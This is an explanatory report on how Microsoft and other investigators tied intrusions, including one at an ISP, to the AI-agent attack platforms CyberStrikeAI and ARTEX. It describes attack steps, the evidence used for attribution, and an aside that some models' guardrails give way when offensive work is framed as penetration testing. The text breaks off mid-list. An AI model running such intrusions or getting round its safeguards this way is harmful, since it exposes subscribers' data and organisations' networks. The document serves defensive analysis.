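# How Microsoft linked the ISP intrusion it disclosed in December 2026 to CyberStrikeAI

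## What Microsoft reported and what CyberStrikeAI is

On 1 December 2026, Microsoft published *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) on its security blog. The post describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider (ISP) and links it to CyberStrikeAI, a platform in which AI agents plan and run security-testing tools. Microsoft made the link because the ISP's compromised machines communicated with a server address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI console, the web page through which a person runs and watches the platform.

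The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft tied the operation to an attacker-controlled copy of CyberStrikeAI. Microsoft said the evidence does not show how the intruder carried out each action, or "how work was divided between the operator and AI capabilities". The operator is the person or group running the attack platform, who may have no connection to the people who wrote it.

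Microsoft disclosed the intrusion in December 2026, but the coverage doesn't say when it took place. CyberStrikeAI's first code went onto GitHub, the public site where programmers share software, on 8 November 2025, so an intrusion run from a CyberStrikeAI console must have happened in the nearly thirteen months between that day and Microsoft's post. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that everything happened "within a few hours, from the first recovered console contact to containment". Geller's *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* (2026) also reports a few hours. In the passage Decipher quotes, Microsoft added that its timings leave out any preparation before the first event it observed, so the intruder could have spent a week studying the ISP beforehand without changing the figure.

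The intruder got in through a custom web application on a Linux server, found the means to log in to a database, and was querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first recovered command. Within 13 minutes, the intruder had also gone from the first server to three peer servers (other servers in the victim's network) and planted web shells on them. A web shell is a script on a web server that lets an intruder run commands through it. When direct connections to the outside failed, the intruder turned a peer server into a relay, a compromised machine that forwards traffic for others.

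Microsoft called the techniques "largely familiar". Skilled intruders used all of them, by hand or with scripts, long before language models could help, so the list of steps alone cannot show that AI was involved. Evidence of AI involvement therefore depends largely on what software was at the other end of the connection and what it can do.

### How CyberStrikeAI works

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner commissions to find weaknesses before someone else does. Testers have long run many separate programs (one lists the machines on a network, another checks a web application for known faults), read their output, and decided what to run next. CyberStrikeAI gathers such programs in one place and uses a language model for much of the reading and deciding.

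Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* quotes the platform's own description from GitHub, which lists more than 100 security tools, an "intelligent orchestration engine", predefined security roles and a set of specialised testing skills. The developer wrote the platform in the programming language Go. Users install it on their own servers, so the developer does not run the copies and ordinarily cannot switch them off.

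The part that does the choosing is the agent: a language model that chooses an action, runs a tool, reads the result and chooses again. To run a tool, the model needs some way of calling programs outside itself. Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* mentions that CyberStrikeAI supports MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which is a common standard for such calls. A run then goes roughly like this:

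1. A person opens the console and sets a goal, which can be quite broad.
2. An agent splits the goal into smaller tasks and picks a sequence of tools for them.
3. The platform runs the tools and returns their output to the agent.
4. The agent reads the output. After a failure it can change a setting, such as a time limit or the encoding of a request, and run the tool again. After a success it uses the result to choose the next task.
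5. Several agents can share the work, in no fixed order, and they keep the same goal while their methods change.

Suppose an authorised tester wants to know whether an outsider could reach a company's customer records. One agent lists the servers it can see. Another reads a web application's settings and finds that the application depends on a database. When a tool's connection to the database times out, the agent sets a longer timeout and tries again. An ordinary script could do this only if its author had foreseen the timeout and written code to handle it, whereas an agent can work from the error message. Decipher draws this contrast with older attack infrastructure, which relied on payloads scripted in advance.

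The platform also handles work after a break-in, managing web shells and command and control (the servers and channels through which an intruder directs compromised machines). Someone using separate programs has to copy addresses, passwords and results from one to the next, and a combined platform removes most of that work. Once a web shell is in place, the same software that found the way in can use the shell to look around the server and try to reach others. Decipher describes this as bridging the gap between initial access to an application and lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to the rest of a network.

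### Manual and automated work from the same console

The operator does not have to leave the agents unsupervised. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) quotes another description of the platform that lists human oversight as a feature, saying it "connects planning, execution, human oversight, evidence, and replay in one auditable workspace".

An operator could give the agents a goal and come back an hour later, read every proposal and redirect the agents when they went wrong, or use the console as an ordinary control panel and send commands through a web shell personally. One person might well do all three over a few hours. They look much alike to the victim, because in each case commands arrive through a web shell and traffic flows to and from the same outside server. Identifying that server identifies the platform, but it doesn't show whether a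 person or an agent chose a given command.

An investigator with the platform's own records might be able to separate many of the agents' choices from the operator's, since a workspace that offers evidence and replay has to store what happened in it. The coverage mentions no such records from the attacker's server.

Some reports go slightly further than Microsoft's sentence stating the link. Geller writes that the attack "leveraged" CyberStrikeAI, and Decipher writes that Microsoft's analysts saw an adversary using it to speed up the attack. Decipher also says, in its own words, that the platform's agents retry operations "without operator intervention" and that the intruder's relay came about "autonomously". The first phrase is a fair account of what the software can do, but the second is a claim about what happened inside the ISP, which Microsoft's statement about the division of work does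 not support. Decipher acknowledges that a human may have guided the operation.

### From open-source project to withdrawal

CyberStrikeAI was free software for almost all the time it was public. After its first code appeared in November 2025, anyone could download the project or fork it, which means making a separate copy under another account that the new owner can change at will. The project's front page told users to run it only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, but an attacker could ignore that instruction.

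In late September 2026, ThreatBook, a China-based cybersecurity company, bought CyberStrikeAI. Veloso (2026) reported the purchase on 2 October in *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push*. ThreatBook said at the time that it would keep the open-source version available and add an enterprise edition. It also said the project had more than 6,600 stars on GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark, and was deployed in more than 2,300 networks.

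ThreatBook kept the promise for less than two months. On 26 November it announced that it was discontinuing the open-source version immediately and had permanently removed the platform and related projects from GitHub and similar sites. It said it did this because attackers worldwide were increasingly using AI penetration-testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI. ThreatBook has replaced the free version with a closed-source edition, which it offers only to enterprises it has verified.

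The Hacker News reports that the project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars before its removal. It links these figures to an archived copy of the GitHub page from 10 October, some weeks before the removal, so the final totals may have been higher. The figures don't measure how many users or attackers the project had, because many people star a project without installing it and a whole team can share one downloaded copy.

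The withdrawal did not remove every copy of the software. Independent forks were still online when The Hacker News reported on it on 30 November, and ThreatBook warned users to question the safety and reliability of any they came across. Copies already installed on people's servers would also have kept running after the project was removed from GitHub. ThreatBook can now vet new customers, but not the people who obtained the software during the previous year. Microsoft published its post about the ISP only five days after the withdrawal was announced.

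### ARTEX

ARTEX is a separate penetration-testing framework, also built around multiple agents, that attackers began using in late 2026. The operator in the ISP case later replaced the CyberStrikeAI console on the same server with a modified ARTEX console called Hounded. ARTEX's history resembles CyberStrikeAI's. According to Decipher, the original developer removed it from GitHub soon after the abuse began, but its use spread anyway. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX in November. Chinese language models were the most common on the attacker-controlled copies covered by the alert, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, fairly low cost and lack of visible guardrails when a user presents the work as penetration testing.

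The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) groups ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI with several similar tools as "agentic offensive frameworks". *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports on CISA's guide to these frameworks, which was published on the same day as Microsoft's post. According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster and against more targets, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they target. This agrees with Microsoft's remark about familiar techniques. The lack of new techniques also makes an investigator's job harder, because every step of an intrusion run through one of these frameworks may be one that a person with older tools would also have taken.

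### Tool attribution and actor attribution

Tool attribution means identifying the software an intruder used. It does not establish who used it, which is called actor attribution. Similarly, an expert may be able to tell with confidence what make of crowbar a burglar used from the marks on a forced door, but everyone who has bought that make remains a possible suspect.

CyberStrikeAI was free, had been public for a year and, by ThreatBook's count, had reached thousands of networks, so knowing that an attacker used it barely narrows the list of suspects. Microsoft's finding is more specific because it concerns one copy on one server. The address and domain of such a server are indicators of compromise, published traces that defenders can search for in their own records. A second victim that finds the same address has reason to suspect a connection with the ISP case, though neither victim has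 been named.

Team Cymru assesses that CyberStrikeAI's developer, who uses the name Ed1s0nZ, has some ties to the Chinese government. Neither that assessment, even if correct, nor ThreatBook's purchase of the project indicates who ran the copy in the ISP case.

The operator may not be the person who wanted the data. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that the frameworks are free and that criminals are still learning to run them; on Russian-language forums, people ask for tutors and offer to work unpaid so they can learn. Gray is watching for hosted services that would run the tools for paying customers. If such services appear, an investigator could identify the people operating a console and still not know who hired them.

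## How earlier attacks were tied to CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, February to November 2026

Investigators at several other companies had connected attacks with CyberStrikeAI earlier in 2026, before Microsoft did, and some had connected attacks with ARTEX. They worked from very different evidence. Team Cymru, which monitors internet traffic, started from a server's reply to a scan. CrowdStrike, a security company, had transcripts of the agents at work.

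### The server used against FortiGate firewalls

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described the earliest case in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), which it posted on 20 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026). Between 11 January and 18 February, an attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices, made by Fortinet, control the traffic between a network and the internet. Their management pages were open to the internet, so the attacker could log in with weak or commonly reused passwords and did not need to exploit a flaw in the devices.

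Amazon could see how the attacker used AI because the attacker had left working files on a publicly accessible server. The files included attack plans that a language model had written, victims' firewall configurations and the source code of the attacker's own tools. Amazon also recognised AI-written code by its style, such as comments that only repeated a function's name. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. The attacker once gave one of them the full internal layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to get into more machines.

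This is good evidence of AI use, though much of it shows a person asking for plans and tools and then trying them. AWS describes an attacker who struggled when conditions differed from the plan and could not debug a failed attempt. CyberStrikeAI's agents can read an error and try something else, so the description does not fit well with a campaign that such agents ran from start to finish. AWS does not mention CyberStrikeAI in its post.

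Team Cymru supplied the name CyberStrikeAI after examining one of two server addresses that Amazon had published. Amazon had described this address, 212.11.64[.]250, as infrastructure for scanning and exploitation. In its records of internet scans, Team Cymru found that a service there had answered with a "CyberStrikeAI" banner. It then searched its NetFlow data and found traffic between the address and a FortiGate device.

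Routers use the NetFlow format to summarise the traffic that passes through them. A record typically gives the two addresses, the ports, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. Team Cymru's records therefore support Amazon's account that the server was contacting firewalls of this kind, but they do not show whether a login succeeded or which program on the server opened the connection. Amazon found mass-scanning scripts among the attacker's files, and their traffic could look the same as CyberStrikeAI's in NetFlow.

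The dates also leave some doubt about how long the server ran CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru last saw the banner on 30 January, while Amazon recorded activity from the address until 18 February. CyberStrikeAI may have kept running for those 19 days without the scanner detecting it, or the attacker may have removed it. The two sources support the claim that a server in the campaign ran CyberStrikeAI for at least part of the time. They don't show how many of the 600 firewalls, if any, the attacker used it to break into.

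### Banner matching and the count of 21 servers

A banner is the text that a network service sends back when another computer connects to it, and it often includes the software's name. Scanning companies connect to various ports (numbered entry points) on very large numbers of addresses and store the replies. An analyst then searches the stored replies for text that only one product sends. Each match gives an address, a port and a date. Microsoft's console match in the ISP case also depends on identifying the software at a particular address.

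Team Cymru found a cumulative total of 21 addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February 2026, after seeing few around the time of the project's release the previous November. Ten had dropped out of view by 12 February, and the other eleven were still visible at some point between 23 and 26 February. Team Cymru's location data placed sixteen in mainland China, Singapore or Hong Kong, three in the United States, one in Japan and one, the FortiGate server, in Switzerland.

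Team Cymru interpreted the figures as a sharp increase in operational use. The figures show more visible servers, but a banner can't distinguish an attacker's copy from an authorised tester's, because both can send the same one. Team Cymru's post describes traffic to targets from only one of the 21 addresses, the one Amazon had already identified. The other 20 may include attackers.

The method also misses some servers. An operator can put the console behind a firewall or allow connections only from chosen addresses, so that the scanner gets no useful reply. Because the code was free to modify, an operator could also change the name in the banner, and a search for "ARTEX" might miss a console renamed Hounded. Scanners check each address only at intervals, so they can miss a server that runs for just an afternoon. One of the 21 addresses belonged to IPv6, the newer address system, which has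 too many addresses for anyone to scan them all.

A banner match can also be misleading. Researchers set up decoy servers that imitate attack tools. Cloud companies reassign addresses when customers leave, so a match from January is weak evidence of who is using the address in March. Banners are most useful when investigators pair them with a dated record of an attack from the same address, as Team Cymru did in the FortiGate case.

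The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026), published on 15 November, reports that investigators had found about 1,000 suspected servers since October. JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted AI tools such as ARTEX, so comparing these counts with Team Cymru's 21 doesn't show how much CyberStrikeAI grew.

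### Files left on attackers' servers

In October, investigators began publishing cases in which they had seen inside the attackers' servers. The attackers had left directories open, as the FortiGate attacker had, but this time the contents included traces of AI agents. On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described infrastructure behind a campaign that stole data from South Korean financial institutions. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site BleepingComputer, adds that the attacker's open directories held session histories and memory files from Claude, Anthropic's language model. A session history records what a person asked the model to do and what the model did next, so it can be very useful to an investigator.

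TrendAI, the enterprise security division of Trend Micro, found CyberStrikeAI on one of three open servers it examined after a run of data leaks from Japanese organisations' web systems. Trend Micro published *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX") (2026) on 23 October. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the servers held attack tools, scripts, target lists, results, logs and command histories.

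On the CyberStrikeAI server, the platform had divided the work among 44 agents, covering everything from the first search for weaknesses to command and control, data theft and report writing. The operation could also produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese. Within a short period in October, it carried out what TrendAI calls validation activity against at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. Validation means checking whether a suspected weakness is real, so being among the 19 does not mean that an organisation was broken into.

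TrendAI found a report in the same format for each organisation, along with an index of evidence. It concluded that these were "outputs of a structured process run by the platform" rather than an operator's notes. That conclusion seems sound, but the matching format is only limited evidence of AI, because ordinary vulnerability scanners have produced reports from templates for decades. The division of labour among the agents is more informative because it reflects how the platform organised the attack. TrendAI did not establish which language models the agents used.

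On one of the other two servers, TrendAI found a campaign that a person had led for 24 days in August and September, with a language model helping to plan it and write tools. The intruder got into a mapping server that still had its default password, and stole land records, Windows passwords and email. On the other server, an experienced person had run at least six campaigns between January and October, using AI only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI found no evidence that the three servers shared an operator.

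All three attackers used AI and left similar kinds of files behind. TrendAI could still distinguish between an agent platform, a person with an AI assistant, and a person with AI-written scripts, because it had the logs and command histories.

### Agent transcripts from an ARTEX controller

The most direct evidence of what agents did came from ARTEX. On 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described attacks on high-value targets by a group it calls VAPOR PANDA and links to China. *CrowdStrike uncovers China-linked AI cyber campaign* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike traced activity against organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days to one ARTEX controller, the server that directs the agents. The whole campaign had more than 200 targets.

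The controller was at times open to outsiders. Bot Mutiny reports that the controller exposed the attackers' tools, files of targets and agent transcripts, and that CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from it. In ARTEX, a main agent assigns work to planning and worker agents, which share a linked record of findings and objectives. A transcript of that work can contain an agent's goal, the tool it chose, the result and its next choice.

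The transcripts also contained instructions from the operator, written in Chinese and labelled "human instruction". The operator told agents to write web shells, extract network administrators' passwords, and find out which machines had security software. At a global pharmaceutical company, the operator asked for Windows machines without Falcon, CrowdStrike's own product. Because the platform had labelled these instructions, CrowdStrike could attribute the choices of target to a person.

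*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's account of an attack on a Greek government body, in which the operator supplied old stolen material and an agent found ways to use it. The operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, which contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's login token and read mailboxes. It then found settings for the organisation's private network in a user's sent mail and combined them with a key that the operator said came from an email leak in May 2024.

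CrowdStrike also identified DeepSeek as the model the group mainly used, although it could not identify a second commercial model. In a single intrusion, the planning agents consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens, which are the fragments of text a model reads, each often a little shorter than a word. An agent typically rereads much of its history before each new choice, so the same text is counted many times. If the history were 100,000 tokens long, for example, 14,000 choices would add up to 1.4 billion. That is still a lot of choices for one intrusion, and the total would be hard to explain if a person had done most of the work and only occasionally asked for help.

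CrowdStrike's figures on speed are less decisive. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, that intruders working by hand typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, while with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500. That is one command every 2.4 seconds, too fast for a person to read each result and type the next command. But a script can also run 1,500 commands in an hour, so the transcripts are needed to show that agents were choosing the commands.

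The number of victims depends on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140 organisations, were either confirmed as compromised or showed evidence that gave it moderate confidence of a successful intrusion. A firmer figure is the nine organisations where, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in. At least 12 more were targets of password-guessing and searches for credentials. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor BleepingComputer's article on it cites confirmation from a government or a victim, and the coverage mostly paraphrases the transcripts, so readers depend on CrowdStrike's selection from them.

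CrowdStrike treats the campaign as separate from another ARTEX case, which Microsoft had made public eight days earlier. Malware Patrol's *Security Signals (10/20/26-11/3/26)* (2026) lists that Microsoft report under 21 October, and the report's title describes a supply-chain compromise (an attack that reaches victims through a supplier's product) and a large-scale campaign by a state. Microsoft had therefore investigated ARTEX before it reported on the ISP.

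### An implant that only follows orders

On 2 November, the security company Kaspersky reported that attackers had used CyberStrikeAI against the education sector in parts of Africa and Latin America. The campaign was smaller than VAPOR PANDA's. Zorz reports that the language model ran on the attackers' command-and-control server, where it planned the next steps and generated commands. The implant, a program the attackers left on the victim's machine to receive those commands, contained no AI.

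This arrangement limits what an investigator can learn from a victim's machine. An investigator who analyses the implant can learn how it communicates and which server controls it, and may recognise code from CyberStrikeAI. Learning about the model requires information about the server, or inferring the model's involvement from the order and timing of the commands. The coverage does not explain how Kaspersky established that a model was running on the server.

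Kaspersky's timeline does allow a comparison within a single intrusion. The attackers first got in by hand, through a compromised database server running Microsoft's SQL Server. They spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed the implant, the pace changed:

- Within two minutes, the attackers had made sure the implant would survive a restart and had examined the machine it was on.
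- Mapping the victim's Windows domain, the group of machines and accounts under central management, then took about five hours.
- A few days later, they spread to other machines, collected passwords from several of them and exported a database, all in less than an hour.

The intrusion took three to four days from the installation of the implant to control of the domain's administrator accounts. The contrast with the manual phase fits Kaspersky's account that a model took over the choice of commands, but there are other possible explanations. A prepared script could handle the routine steps of the first two minutes equally well, and the attackers already had a day's knowledge of the network when they installed the implant. The later hour is better evidence, since moving through an unfamiliar network usually means reacting to what one finds there. A record of the failures and corrections along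 the way would strengthen that evidence.

Kaspersky also noticed that the attackers' server mostly restarted during business hours, which suggests that somebody was looking after it, though servers can restart for other reasons. According to Zorz, in both this campaign and VAPOR PANDA's, a person picked the targets and set the goals while a model decided which commands to run.

### Logs from the victim's side

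In most intrusions, investigators can't examine the attacker's server and have to rely on the victim's records. *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, a report by the log-search software company Elastic, is based on records from CloudTrail, a service that logs requests to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. An entry typically includes the identity that made the request (a user or role with its own permissions), the time, the address it came from and the action. The records cover an intrusion that Elastic attributes to CyberStrikeAI and that involved eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days.

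The title refers to 56 requests sent in 141 milliseconds, or about one every 2.5 milliseconds. No person can click or type that fast, so the requests must have been automated. But the burst alone does not establish that the intrusion was "AI-run", as Elastic calls it. A language model needs far longer than 2.5 milliseconds to produce even a short reply, so it could not have read the result of each request before choosing the next. Some program must have sent the 56 requests as a batch. An AI agent may have run that program or even written it, but a person could have produced the same burst with an ordinary script.

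In a log like this, the pauses between bursts may be better evidence of AI than the bursts themselves. An agent that takes several seconds after an error and then sends a corrected request leaves a different pattern from a script that ignores the error. A person can leave the same pattern, but usually takes longer. The 16-day duration is inconclusive, because an agent might have worked continuously or an operator might have started a short run every few days.

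A log also rarely shows which platform was behind a request, so an investigator has to match something in it, such as the source address, with outside information about the tool. For ARTEX, some of that information came from the FBI's alert of 13 November, which included indicators of compromise and a description of the attackers' methods, according to Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*. A company that finds one of those indicators in its logs has a reason to suspect ARTEX, but still has to work out what the agents did.

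In an earlier attack, in September, an intruder broke into the network of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a group that finds security flaws and warns the people affected. Bot Mutiny, again drawing on BleepingComputer, reports that DIVD identified the tool as ARTEX and attributed the attack to an AI agent acting autonomously. The intruder went from initial access to full control of a machine in 12 minutes, and the attack generated more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts. The number of scripts is the most interesting figure because an ordinary scanner can send 450,000 requests but doesn't write new programs as it goes. If the scripts differed from one another and suited what the intruder had just found, they would be strong evidence that a model was writing them. But a simple generator would explain them if they were mostly copies with a changed address, and the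 coverage doesn't specify which kind they were.

### How the kinds of evidence compare

Investigators got their best evidence when attackers carelessly left files open to the internet, as with the South Korean case, the three servers that TrendAI examined and VAPOR PANDA's controller. Operators who secure their servers may use agents differently, perhaps with closer supervision, and the published cases would not show this.

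The table ranks evidence from weakest to strongest for showing what the AI did. The order would change for the simpler question of which tool was used, because a banner can be more helpful there than a victim's logs. An implant ranks above logs because it can lead investigators to its command server and may share code with a known platform.

| Evidence | Main example | What it can show about the tool | What it can show about the AI's part |
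|---|---|---|---|
| Server banner | FortiGate server, Team Cymru | A copy was answering at an address on a given date | Nothing; the copy may have been idle |
| Victim-side logs | AWS accounts, Elastic | Little, without a match to a known address or other trace | Automation, and sometimes a pattern of errors and corrections |
| Implant | Educational institutions, Zorz on Kaspersky | Which server sent the commands, and possibly which platform | Little by itself; the timing of commands may suggest a model |
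| Exposed controller | Japanese targets, The Hacker News on TrendAI | The platform itself, with its settings and results | How the platform divided the work among its agents |
| Agent transcript | VAPOR PANDA, Lagonsin on CrowdStrike | The framework and often the model | Which steps the agents chose and which the operator ordered |

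## The intrusion as Microsoft reconstructed it

Microsoft worked mainly from records on the victim's side. Nexo Causal's *Microsoft descreve invasão a provedor de internet com apoio de IA* (2026), a Portuguese summary of BleepingComputer's coverage, reports that endpoint telemetry confirmed the commands, processes, file operations, database queries and some network events. Endpoint telemetry is security software's record of activity on the machine where it runs. It can include the text of each command, which makes it more detailed than the request logs in Elastic's AWS case. The order of events is therefore one of the better-supported parts of Microsoft's account.

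### From the web application to the subscriber records

The intruder got in through a custom application that ran on PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The intruder could run commands on the server through this application.

The first commands that Microsoft recovered checked which account the intruder was using, which version of the kernel (the core of the operating system) the server ran, what restrictions applied to PHP, and which application files might be useful. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft said the activity then focused on the parts of the application that handled database access "rather than broad host discovery". Intruders who don't know what a server is for often survey the whole machine first, so the early focus on the database suggests that this one had a goal set in advance or knew something about the application. However, the application's files may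 simply have made the database easy to spot.

A web application has to log in to its database, so its server usually holds the password or some way of getting it. The intruder recovered the connection details from the configuration files. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that the intruder also read the routines the application used to decode stored credentials. If so, encoding the credentials gave the ISP little protection, because the decoding routines were on the same server.

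The database was an Oracle system on another machine. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, Oracle и искусственный интеллект. Рецепт массового взлома интернет-провайдера* ("Linux, Oracle and artificial intelligence. A recipe for the mass hacking of an internet provider"), reports that the intruder queried it with the application's own helper code. The intruder therefore did not need to install a separate database program. The queries may also have been harder to notice, since they came from a server that queried the database every day, through code written for that purpose.

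About seven minutes after the first recovered command, the intruder was querying subscriber records. The queries covered:

- names
- addresses
- telephone numbers
- account identifiers
- the locations of connections
- network identifiers for subscribers' equipment

The coverage mentions no passwords, payment details or contents of communications among the data queried. The records could still be sensitive when combined. Someone who holds both the network identifiers and the addresses may be able to work out which household is behind an identifier, as an ISP often can.

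The queries became more specific as the intruder learned how the ISP had organised its data. The intruder first read the schema, which describes a database's tables and columns, then counted records, checked which fields contained data and looked at samples. The counts and field checks would have shown the intruder which tables were worth joining. The intruder then joined related tables. For example, if one table lists account numbers with names and another lists the same account numbers with equipment, a join matches the account numbers and puts each name beside that person's equipment.

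### Three peer servers and a relay

The intruder found connected web services through the first server's application settings and sent them test requests until one turned out to have an upload handler. An upload handler is the part of an application that receives files from users, such as scanned forms. If it accepts PHP files and stores them where the web server will run them, anyone who can reach it can plant a web shell.

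Within 13 minutes of the first recovered command, the intruder had used this route to put PHP web shells on three peer servers. The Hacker News reports that the intruder found the route once and then reused it. Finding the upload handler probably took most of the effort, and repeating the upload would have taken much less time.

The intruder also deployed native executables, which are compiled programs that the operating system runs directly. Unlike a web shell, which normally acts only when it receives a web request, a native program can keep running and hold a connection open. The coverage has little detail about what these programs did. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says AI Hacking Tool Breached an ISP in 13 Minutes*, writes that the intruder deployed them after building the relay, to deepen the foothold, but the Microsoft passage that Decipher quotes mentions the executables first. The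 order is uncertain, and the two steps may well have overlapped.

Some of the compromised servers could not connect directly to the intruder's external server. The intruder found a peer server with different network access and set it up as a relay within minutes. Antipov explains that the intruder's other programs then connected to local listeners (programs waiting for connections inside the ISP's network) instead of to a public address. A defender who checks only whether a suspicious program contacts the internet would miss this traffic, because the program contacts a neighbouring server that relays it outside.

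The observed activity lasted a few hours and ended when defenders cut the intruder off. The coverage doesn't report who noticed the intrusion, what revealed it or how the defenders stopped it.

### Work that overlapped

Microsoft said that the intruder's efforts to collect data, spread to peer servers and set up the relay overlapped. The queries on subscriber records had started by about minute seven, but the coverage doesn't say when they stopped. Antipov writes that the intruder was gaining access to more machines before the data collection was over.

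Because the jobs overlapped, the two timings show only the points by which the intruder had reached certain results, not how long each job took. The search for an upload handler, for example, may have begun at minute three, while another set of commands was still looking for the database password. Taking the three servers may therefore have lasted longer than the six minutes between minute seven and minute 13.

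It also made the intrusion harder to stop. If the ISP's staff had noticed the database queries at minute 13 and shut down only the first server, the intruder would still have had web shells on three others. For this reason, Antipov reports, Microsoft advises victims of such intrusions to check everything the compromised application could reach, including databases and linked accounts, and to replace any exposed passwords and keys.

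Overlapping work is consistent with CyberStrikeAI, in which several agents can share a goal, but it is weak evidence of AI. Two people could divide the work in the same way, or one person could leave a long query running in one window while testing web services in another. The intruder's repeated corrections after failures are better evidence of whether AI was helping.

### What the 7 and 13 minutes measure

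Microsoft's account contains four measures of time, and they do not all start from the same event.

| Figure | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 minutes | First recovered command | Queries on subscriber records |
| Within 13 minutes | First recovered command | Web shells on three peer servers |
| "Within minutes" | Failure of direct outbound connections | A working internal relay |
| "A few hours" | First recovered contact with the console | Containment |

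The times of seven and 13 minutes are based only on "recovered" commands, those that survive in investigators' records. If the intruder ran earlier commands that the security software did not capture, the true times were longer. The coverage gives no sign that this happened, but the wording allows for it.

Microsoft's timings don't include the preparation, which includes finding the application and working out how to run commands through it. Intruders can often download a ready-made exploit for a known flaw in widely used software, but one is much less likely to exist for an application that only one company uses. A person or an agent therefore probably had to examine this application specifically.

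The seven minutes are hard to judge as a measure of skill or speed without knowing how much of that work was done beforehand. An intruder new to the application would have had to read unfamiliar code, find the credentials, get the login to work and make sense of the database in that time, which would be very fast for a person working by hand. But someone who had already obtained the source code, or had tried the route a day earlier, could do it without much trouble.

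The two longer measures may not begin together either. A compromised machine could have contacted the console before or after the first recovered command, and the coverage doesn't give the gap. Even so, the first 13 minutes were clearly a small part of the observed activity. They would be about 7% of it if the intrusion lasted three hours and both measures began at about the same time.

Several headlines lost these distinctions. Faisal's says an AI tool breached an ISP in 13 minutes, although the article correctly gives that time for the three web shells and says the whole operation lasted a few hours. *13 minuti per bucare un ISP* ("13 minutes to breach an ISP") (Fadda, 2026) makes the same mistake in its title and another in its text, which includes the native executables and the relay in the 13 minutes. Microsoft's quoted statements include only the web shells. The relay took minutes to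 build after direct connections failed, but the coverage doesn't say when in the intrusion that happened.

The intruder had already breached the ISP and was running commands on one of its servers when the 13-minute count began. The intruder then remained active past minute 13 until containment, probably hours later. "Breached in 13 minutes" is therefore wrong about both the start and the end. The headline in The Hacker News more accurately gives 13 minutes as the time in which the attack compromised three peer servers.

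### What the coverage leaves out

None of the coverage names the ISP or the country where it operates, so outsiders can't easily check Microsoft's account against a statement from the ISP or a notice to its customers. Antipov writes that Microsoft also does not say how many customers were affected. The queries included record counts, so the intruder may well know how many subscribers the database held, but the counts do not show how many of those records the intruder read.

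The flaw that let the intruder in is also unknown. ThreatRoundup notes that Microsoft named no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The catalogue mostly covers software that many organisations use, so the lack of a CVE for a custom application isn't surprising. But without a description of the flaw, readers can't tell whether finding it took skill or whether a basic scanner would have caught it.

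Reports differ most on whether subscriber data left the ISP's network. Decipher writes of "data exfiltration", and Antipov refers to customers whose data the intruders stole. Nexo Causal summarises a BleepingComputer article whose web address includes the words "steal customer data". In the statements quoted by The Hacker News and Decipher, Microsoft says only that the records were queried.

The intruder probably stole at least a few records, but the published evidence doesn't establish that they copied subscriber data in bulk. Whoever runs a command remotely normally gets its output back, so when the intruder looked at sample records, some of them probably reached a machine outside the ISP. That could have been only 20 records. Copying the whole subscriber database would usually leave other traces, such as a large export file or a long outbound transfer. The coverage reports no such traces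 and no volume of data. Endpoint telemetry may not settle the question, because according to Nexo Causal it confirmed only some network events, and traffic through the relay would have been harder to connect with the server it came from.

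## The attacker's server and the CyberStrikeAI console

Microsoft's link between the ISP intrusion and CyberStrikeAI depends on which outside server the compromised machines communicated with and what software was running there. As The Hacker News reports it, the reasoning has three steps:

1. The compromised machines communicated with the address 2.26.80[.]51. (The square brackets stop software from turning the address into a working link.)
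2. The web interface at that address, and at an associated domain, internet-money[.]xyz, served a CyberStrikeAI console.
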